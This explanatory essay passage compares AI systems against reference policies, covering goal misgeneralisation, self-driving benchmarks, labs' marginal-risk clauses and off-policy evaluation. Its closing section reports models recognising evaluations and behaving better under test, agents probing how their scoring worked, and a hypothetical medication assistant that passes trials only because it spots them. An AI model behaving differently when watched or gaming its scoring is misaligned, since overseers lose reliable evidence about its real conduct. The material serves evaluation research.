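Estimating regret is still the main practical obstacle. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues found in *No Regrets* that the usual estimates don't correlate with true regret. One response, adopted in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), is to choose levels by "learnability", p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate. Learnability is highest for levels the student solves half the time. It could be a poor defence against wrong goals, though. A mouse that always ignores cheese outside the corner has a success rate of zero in the mazes that would reveal its wrong goal, so their learnability is zero and the method would skip them.

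Mead and colleagues propose a better estimate of regret. Their example is a maze where a locked door sometimes blocks the only route, so the student must first fetch a key. Such mazes are rare and hard, and they are missed by the usual estimates, which require the student to have done well at least occasionally. The new estimate is based on moments when the student's prospects get worse, which suggest that the student could have done better. In their tests, the new estimate outperformed the older ones. But to exclude impossible levels, it gives a score of zero to any level the student has never solved, so it might also exclude a maze in which the mouse has never reached the cheese.

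Retraining after conditions change may not remove an old goal either. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, most of them in two stages with different targets. They then offered the agents pairs of objects, including some with colours and shapes the agents had never seen. The choices were consistent enough that, in 90% of pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. Features of the first target continued to attract agents after the second stage, even when the second target lacked them.

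Continual learning has a similar limit, according to *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?* In one of its examples, an agent that never stops learning still cuts down trees as fast as it can until none are left, although slower cutting would have earned more reward. The agent recovers because the trees eventually grow back, but if they hadn't, it would have learned to slow down too late.

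### The best possible policy or a trusted panel

Comparing an AI with the best possible policy removes the panel's blind spots. When the new class of drug arrives, the assistant's 304 errors give a regret of 4 against the pharmacist, but 304 against a checker that is always right. But the best possible policy is best only according to the written reward, and it may do things that no trusted person would. It is also usually unknown, whereas the hospital can run its three checkers and count their errors.

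*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) points out that regret against the best possible policy also does not show whether the AI has done harm. Suppose the world would score 70 points without the AI. If the best possible policy would raise that to 100, an AI with a regret of 25 leaves the world at 75, which is better than without the AI. If the best possible policy would reach only 85, the same regret leaves the world at 60, which is worse than without the AI.

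Marklund and colleagues therefore use the world without the AI as the dividing line between benefit and harm. To measure how bad the harm is, they add a second reference point, the value of a world unrelated to what people want. In the computer game Minecraft, this could be a random arrangement of blocks where a player's city used to be. If V_none and V_unrelated are the two values, performance V is catastrophic to degree c, between 0 and 1, when

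$$V \;\le\; V_{\text{none}} - c\,\big(V_{\text{none}} - V_{\text{unrelated}}\big)$$

If the unrelated world is worth 10, an AI that leaves the world at 60 has undone a sixth of the difference.

The definition averages over everything the designer considers possible, so a failure under rare conditions can still go undetected. An AI that raises the value to 80 in 99% of cases and destroys everything of value in the rest, leaving 10, has an average of 79.3. This is well above 70, so the AI's performance does not count as harmful under the definition.

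## Where are reference policies already the standard, and can the gap be measured?

British law already includes a comparison with the world without the AI. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write principles for deciding which self-driving vehicles may use the roads. Under the Act's section *Statement of safety principles* (2024), the principles must aim for the vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for British roads to become safer than they would have been without the vehicles. A vehicle could achieve the first aim but not the second. One respondent to a government call for evidence warned that very cautious self-driving cars might provoke human drivers into driving more aggressively. Crashes between those drivers would count only under the second aim.

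Regulators and companies have done more in driving than in most fields to turn a trusted human into a reference policy they can test AI systems against.

### The careful and competent driver

The phrase is already the legal benchmark for human driving, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The government published draft principles for self-driving vehicles in the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* in June 2026. Comments were due by 9 September, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

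The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act allows. In 2022 the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, proposed three possible reference drivers: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and the average driver. The average is the loosest because it includes people who drive drunk or distracted. Some respondents thought even the careful and competent driver was too low a standard for machines that never get tired. The government answered that nobody had a measurable definition of a higher standard, and that a stricter British rule would delay deployment.

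The ten draft principles mostly describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic laws, anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The government considered a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It decided against one because early deployments would be too small to show whether a vehicle had met it, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. So the draft contains no regret bound in the mathematical sense, and officials will have to judge whether a vehicle drives as a careful and competent person would.

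*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that UN and European rules also leave the choice of measure open, since a comparison with a competent, careful driver could rest on crash statistics, rule violations or effects on traffic flow. A car that often brakes unnecessarily might break few rules but still disrupt traffic. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more specific reference, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

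### Driver models in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and do all the driving for part of a journey. Such a system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To decide what is preventable, regulators can simulate a skilled and attentive driver in the same situation. If the simulated driver crashes too, they can class the collision as unpreventable and excuse the system. This method compares the system with the simulated driver one scenario at a time, so good results in other scenarios cannot offset a preventable crash.

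The regulation offers two models of this driver. The threshold model reacts only when the other car crosses fixed limits. When a car in the next lane strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, the model allows 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. It then brakes hard, but only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away. The Fuzzy Safety Model predicts where both cars are heading and slows down gently if their paths might cross. Its developers explain in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) that models that can only do nothing or brake at full force leave out defensive driving. They found that anticipation greatly reduces the number of scenarios that count as unpreventable, so adding their model to the regulation raised the standard.

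Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, checked both models against real drivers. They used recordings of 38 near-crashes in which another car cut in abruptly. For each one, they removed the driver's braking and kept the car at a constant speed until a model braked.

| | Threshold model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
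| Median start of braking, compared with the real driver | 0.5 seconds later | 0.7 seconds earlier |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

With no braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. The threshold model's three crashes all happened when the other car moved sideways quickly. A car moving sideways at 2 metres per second gets about 2.7 metres from the centre of its 3.5-metre lane before the model can brake. The Fuzzy Safety Model sometimes braked too early. In five events it braked more than 2 seconds before the human did, and once it braked for a car two lanes away.

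The real drivers have a perfect record partly because the study used near-crashes and excluded crashes. The exclusion probably had little effect, because only 3 of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes. Two thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues doubt that the group was more careful than average. A regulator who relied on the threshold model could therefore excuse a system for crashes that fairly ordinary drivers avoided, while one who relied on the Fuzzy Safety Model might fail a system for a crash that no human could have prevented.

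The verdict also depends on how the simulation describes the traffic. The regulation's method reduces a cut-in to a few numbers, with the other car moving at a constant speed. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) ran four driver models on real manoeuvres recorded on German motorways and on simplified versions of them. The simplification significantly changed which scenarios the models failed. The size of the effect varied with the manoeuvre, the driver model and whether a failure meant a collision or a close call.

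### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has its own reference driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). It represents a sober driver who is looking at the danger when it arises. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, note that no human is always so attentive. The model's response times come from data on real drivers who had their eyes on the road, and are shorter when a danger develops abruptly. The simulation tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever turns out best, whereas a real driver would have to choose without knowing the result.

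Waymo's software passes if it does at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and serious injuries within each group of similar scenarios. The groups prevent good results with cars from hiding bad ones with pedestrians. Waymo can make the test stricter by shortening NIEON's response time, and it uses a shorter one for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles. Before launching in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and the software met the criterion. However, when Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when test drivers had taken over, a quarter involved situations that the scenarios did not cover, and Waymo added more.

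Waymo's researchers also used NIEON to study real fatal crashes. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) used reconstructions of crashes over ten years in Chandler, Arizona. They took 16 conflicts in which a driver had to respond to someone else's sudden, dangerous action. They simulated each one twice, replacing that driver with Waymo's software and then with NIEON.

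| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two crashes in 16 could easily be chance. The injury results are stronger evidence, because the risk was lower with Waymo's software in every simulated event.

NIEON can only show how well the software reacts. Scanlon and colleagues explain that NIEON inherits whatever Waymo's vehicle was doing before the conflict, including its speed. The comparison is a form of external regret, since the reference driver takes over in a situation the AI helped to create. Changes to the software can also affect how the reference behaves. In an example from Kusano and colleagues, a new release braked earlier and harder for pedestrians than the previous one, and had more simulated collisions in one group of scenarios. But the change also affected when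 NIEON began to react, so the comparison worsened by only one collision, and the release passed.

### A change of reference driver

In January 2026 a Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. The car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo's model predicts that a "fully attentive human driver" would have hit her at about 14 mph, so the software did much better than the driver it was compared with.

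Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, used a different reference driver. He told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that a careful, competent human would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off beforehand or taken another route. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, took up the same question in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened an investigation into whether the car had shown appropriate caution. There were other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, reports that the limit where the car hit the child was 25 mph, but that a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier.

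By a rough calculation, a car that approached at 15 mph instead of 17 mph and braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped before reaching the girl. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. Braking from 17 mph to 6 mph lowers the square by 253 (289 − 36), and the square of 15 is only 225. Waymo's attentive human, who braked later, would have had to approach at about 10 mph to stop in time.

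| Reference driver | Verdict on Waymo |
|---|---|
| Average human driver | Better: 68% fewer crashes per mile |
| Attentive driver at the same speed | Better: hit the girl at under 6 mph instead of 14 mph |
| Careful driver who had already slowed to 10 mph | Worse: the careful driver would probably have stopped in time |

The 68% comes from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the IIHS, an American insurance institute, of crashes serious enough for people to report to the police. All three verdicts can be correct, so a company's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers means little unless the company specifies which drivers.

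### Baselines that move

A reference can also change over time. Britain aims to cut deaths and serious injuries on its roads by 65% by 2035. If human drivers achieved that by themselves, a car only as safe as today's average driver would be almost three times as dangerous as the average driver of 2035. A rising baseline like this makes the standard stricter, but AI companies have written rules that allow their baseline to fall.

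Marginal risk is the risk that a new model adds to some baseline, such as a world without the model. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reviewed the safety frameworks that 13 organisations had published by October 2025. At least six referred to marginal risk in a way that could make competitors' models the baseline. The clearest provisions were these:

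- Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.
- OpenAI could adjust its safeguards once it had rigorously confirmed that a competitor had released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It had to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.
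- Google DeepMind could lower its recommended security for a model that was not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

The argument for such provisions is that if a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from one model, strict safeguards on an equally capable one may be very burdensome and protect nobody.

Williams and colleagues reply that this is true only under conditions that often aren't met. The terrorist has to know about the weaker model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to the total even if the first is just as bad. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is nearly 2%. Companies also know little about one another's safeguards,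 so a company that underestimates a competitor's safeguards could adopt weaker ones while believing it was matching them.

Mistakes of this kind can accumulate. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and each model is 10% riskier than the other company's last one, whether by deliberate allowance or misjudgement. The risk is 2.6 times the original after 10 releases and nearly 11 times after 25, although each company could truthfully say that it had added very little. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards above its competitor's would prevent this increase if its measurements were accurate, but it would still allow safeguards to fall almost to the level of the least careful developer. The regret criterion normally uses the best member of the panel as its benchmark, whereas these provisions can let the worst member set it. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline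 persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

Under the American 510(k) process, a manufacturer can get a medical device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The new device can then be the predicate for the next one, so long chains of comparisons can develop. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced a hip implant that its maker had recalled through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. If each device in a chain of 20 had a failure rate 2% higher than its predicate's, no ordinary trial would detect any single increase, but the last device would fail 49% more often than the original. Comparing each new device with the original as well as with its predicate would reveal the cumulative increase. AI companies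 could do the same by keeping one fixed baseline, such as the models available in 2023.

### An exemplary professional

Anthropic also uses a reference person to guide its models' behaviour. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, it suggests that Claude ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for the ways it differs from such a person. For example, Claude often cannot verify who it is talking to or consult a colleague, and because many copies run at once, they can all make the same mistake.

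This test resembles the careful and competent driver standard, but it doesn't set a measured bound. The professional is imaginary, so nobody can give them the same 1,000 cases and count their errors. The test also has no stated loss or tolerance. Claude itself imagines the professional, makes the adjustments and decides whether its own conduct matches. If training had given Claude a distorted idea of good professional conduct, its answers could pass the test as Claude understood it and still be wrong.

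The test has one advantage over a limit on total loss, which is that it applies to how Claude does a task as well as to the result. A conscientious pharmacist would not edit the audit log, even if doing so produced a very good score. The test also gives some guidance on tasks that have no panel. To turn it into a measurement, Anthropic could ask experienced professionals to do a random sample of Claude's tasks, and have independent judges grade both sets of work without knowing who did which. That would replace the ideal professional with ordinary ones, who make mistakes and disagree.

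### Estimating what the reference would have done

The hospital could count the pharmacist's 12 errors because the pharmacist checked every order. Usually only one policy acts, so the reference's result is a counterfactual. For example, nobody can observe how a careful driver would have handled that morning in Santa Monica.

Simulation can fill the gap, but it has to include guesses about how other people would behave. In Olleja and colleagues' simulations, the other car always followed its recorded path, whatever the simulated driver did. A real driver in that car might have noticed the danger and swerved back. Kusano and colleagues left out any later collision with a third vehicle, because estimating that risk would have meant predicting how other drivers would react.

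Off-policy evaluation uses records of one policy to estimate how another would have done. The simplest method is importance weighting. Suppose an AI gives a certain drug to 20% of patients in some situation, and the reference policy would give it to 60%. The patients who got the drug are then underrepresented by a factor of three, so each of them counts three times. If b is the AI's policy, π the reference and L_i the total loss in record i, the estimate from n records of H steps each is

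$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

where s_{i,t} is the situation at step t of record i and a_{i,t} is the action the AI took. The estimate is correct on average, provided that the AI sometimes takes every action the reference would take. But the ratios multiply, and over a long task the product can become enormous.

Suppose an AI manages each patient's care through a series of decisions, and a rulebook prescribes one action for each decision. The AI takes the prescribed action with probability 10/11. The ratio of the rulebook's probability of taking the AI's chosen action to the AI's own probability is therefore 1.1 when they agree and zero when they don't. Only patients for whom the AI agreed with the rulebook at every step provide information about how well the rulebook would perform.

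| Decisions per patient | Weight of a fully matching record | Records needed, on average, to find one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 117 | 117 |
| 100 | 13,800 | 13,800 |
| 200 | 190 million | 190 million |

Even though the AI and the rulebook agree on 91% of decisions, the estimate of the rulebook's death rate is worthless. With 10,000 patients and 100 decisions each, there is a 48% chance that no patient's record matches the rulebook on all 100 decisions. The estimated death rate is then zero, however dangerous the rulebook is. If exactly one record matches and that patient died, the estimate is 138%.

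Rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1 keeps the estimate below 100%, but the estimate still depends on a handful of patients. A model that predicts the outcome of each action avoids huge weights but adds its own errors. Some methods use weighted data to correct the model's predictions. None of these methods provides much information about actions the AI never took. A human reference is harder to use because the formula needs the probability that the pharmacist would have chosen each action, and nobody can look that up. Where this is ethical, randomly assigning some patients to the reference policy avoids the need for weights.

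### How many trials rare harms need

Even when both policies run side by side, chance can hide the gap. The assistant's 14 errors and the pharmacist's 12 came from only 1,000 orders. If their true error rates were 1.4% and 1.2% and their errors were unrelated, the hospital would need about 51,000 orders to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the assistant made all of the pharmacist's errors and two more in every 1,000 orders, about 4,000 would be enough, because the shared errors cancel out. This is a strong reason to test both on the same orders rather than on separate sets.

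Rare harms need far larger samples. If a harm has probability p per trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n trials without a single event, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. A thousand orders without a fatal error show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 333. To show that it is below one in a million, the hospital would need about 3 million orders without a death.

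Self-driving cars show how much data it can take to measure the gap. Axios reports that crashes kill nearly 40,000 people a year in the United States. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so there are about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that its cars do no worse than this average, a company would need about 250 million miles without any deaths. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which would barely be enough even if nobody had died. Those miles also cover years of software changes, and the record of an early version is weak evidence about the current one. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the average, it would take around 5 billion miles, 18 times Waymo's total, to show that they were safer at all.

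This is why Waymo tests its software on thousands of dangerous scenarios instead of waiting for them to occur. Concentrating on hard cases gives far more information per test. But Kusano and colleagues did not weight their scenarios by how often they arise, so their results can't be used to estimate an overall crash rate. That would require knowing how common each kind of danger is, which again takes a lot of ordinary driving.

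### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a system behaves in use as it did in the test, but AI models can often tell the two apart. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) used 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. That model is now well over a year old. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 clearly knew they were being scored, since METR concluded that they had mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked.

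A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and some evidence suggests it does. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some cases when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test.

Suppose a medication assistant makes 12 errors per 1,000 orders when it recognises a test and 30 when it does not. If it recognises nine test orders in ten, we would expect about 14 errors in a 1,000-order trial, the same number the hospital counted. It would pass easily, then make 30 errors per 1,000 orders in real use, far above the limit of 17. A larger trial would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the error rate during testing.

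The hospital could avoid this problem by testing on live orders. After the assistant had given its verdict, the hospital would randomly select some orders for the pharmacist to check without seeing that verdict. The assistant could not behave differently on those orders, because it could not know which ones would be selected. But if the pharmacist checked one order in 20, the hospital would need about a million orders to collect the 51,000 comparisons required to tell 14 errors per 1,000 from 12.
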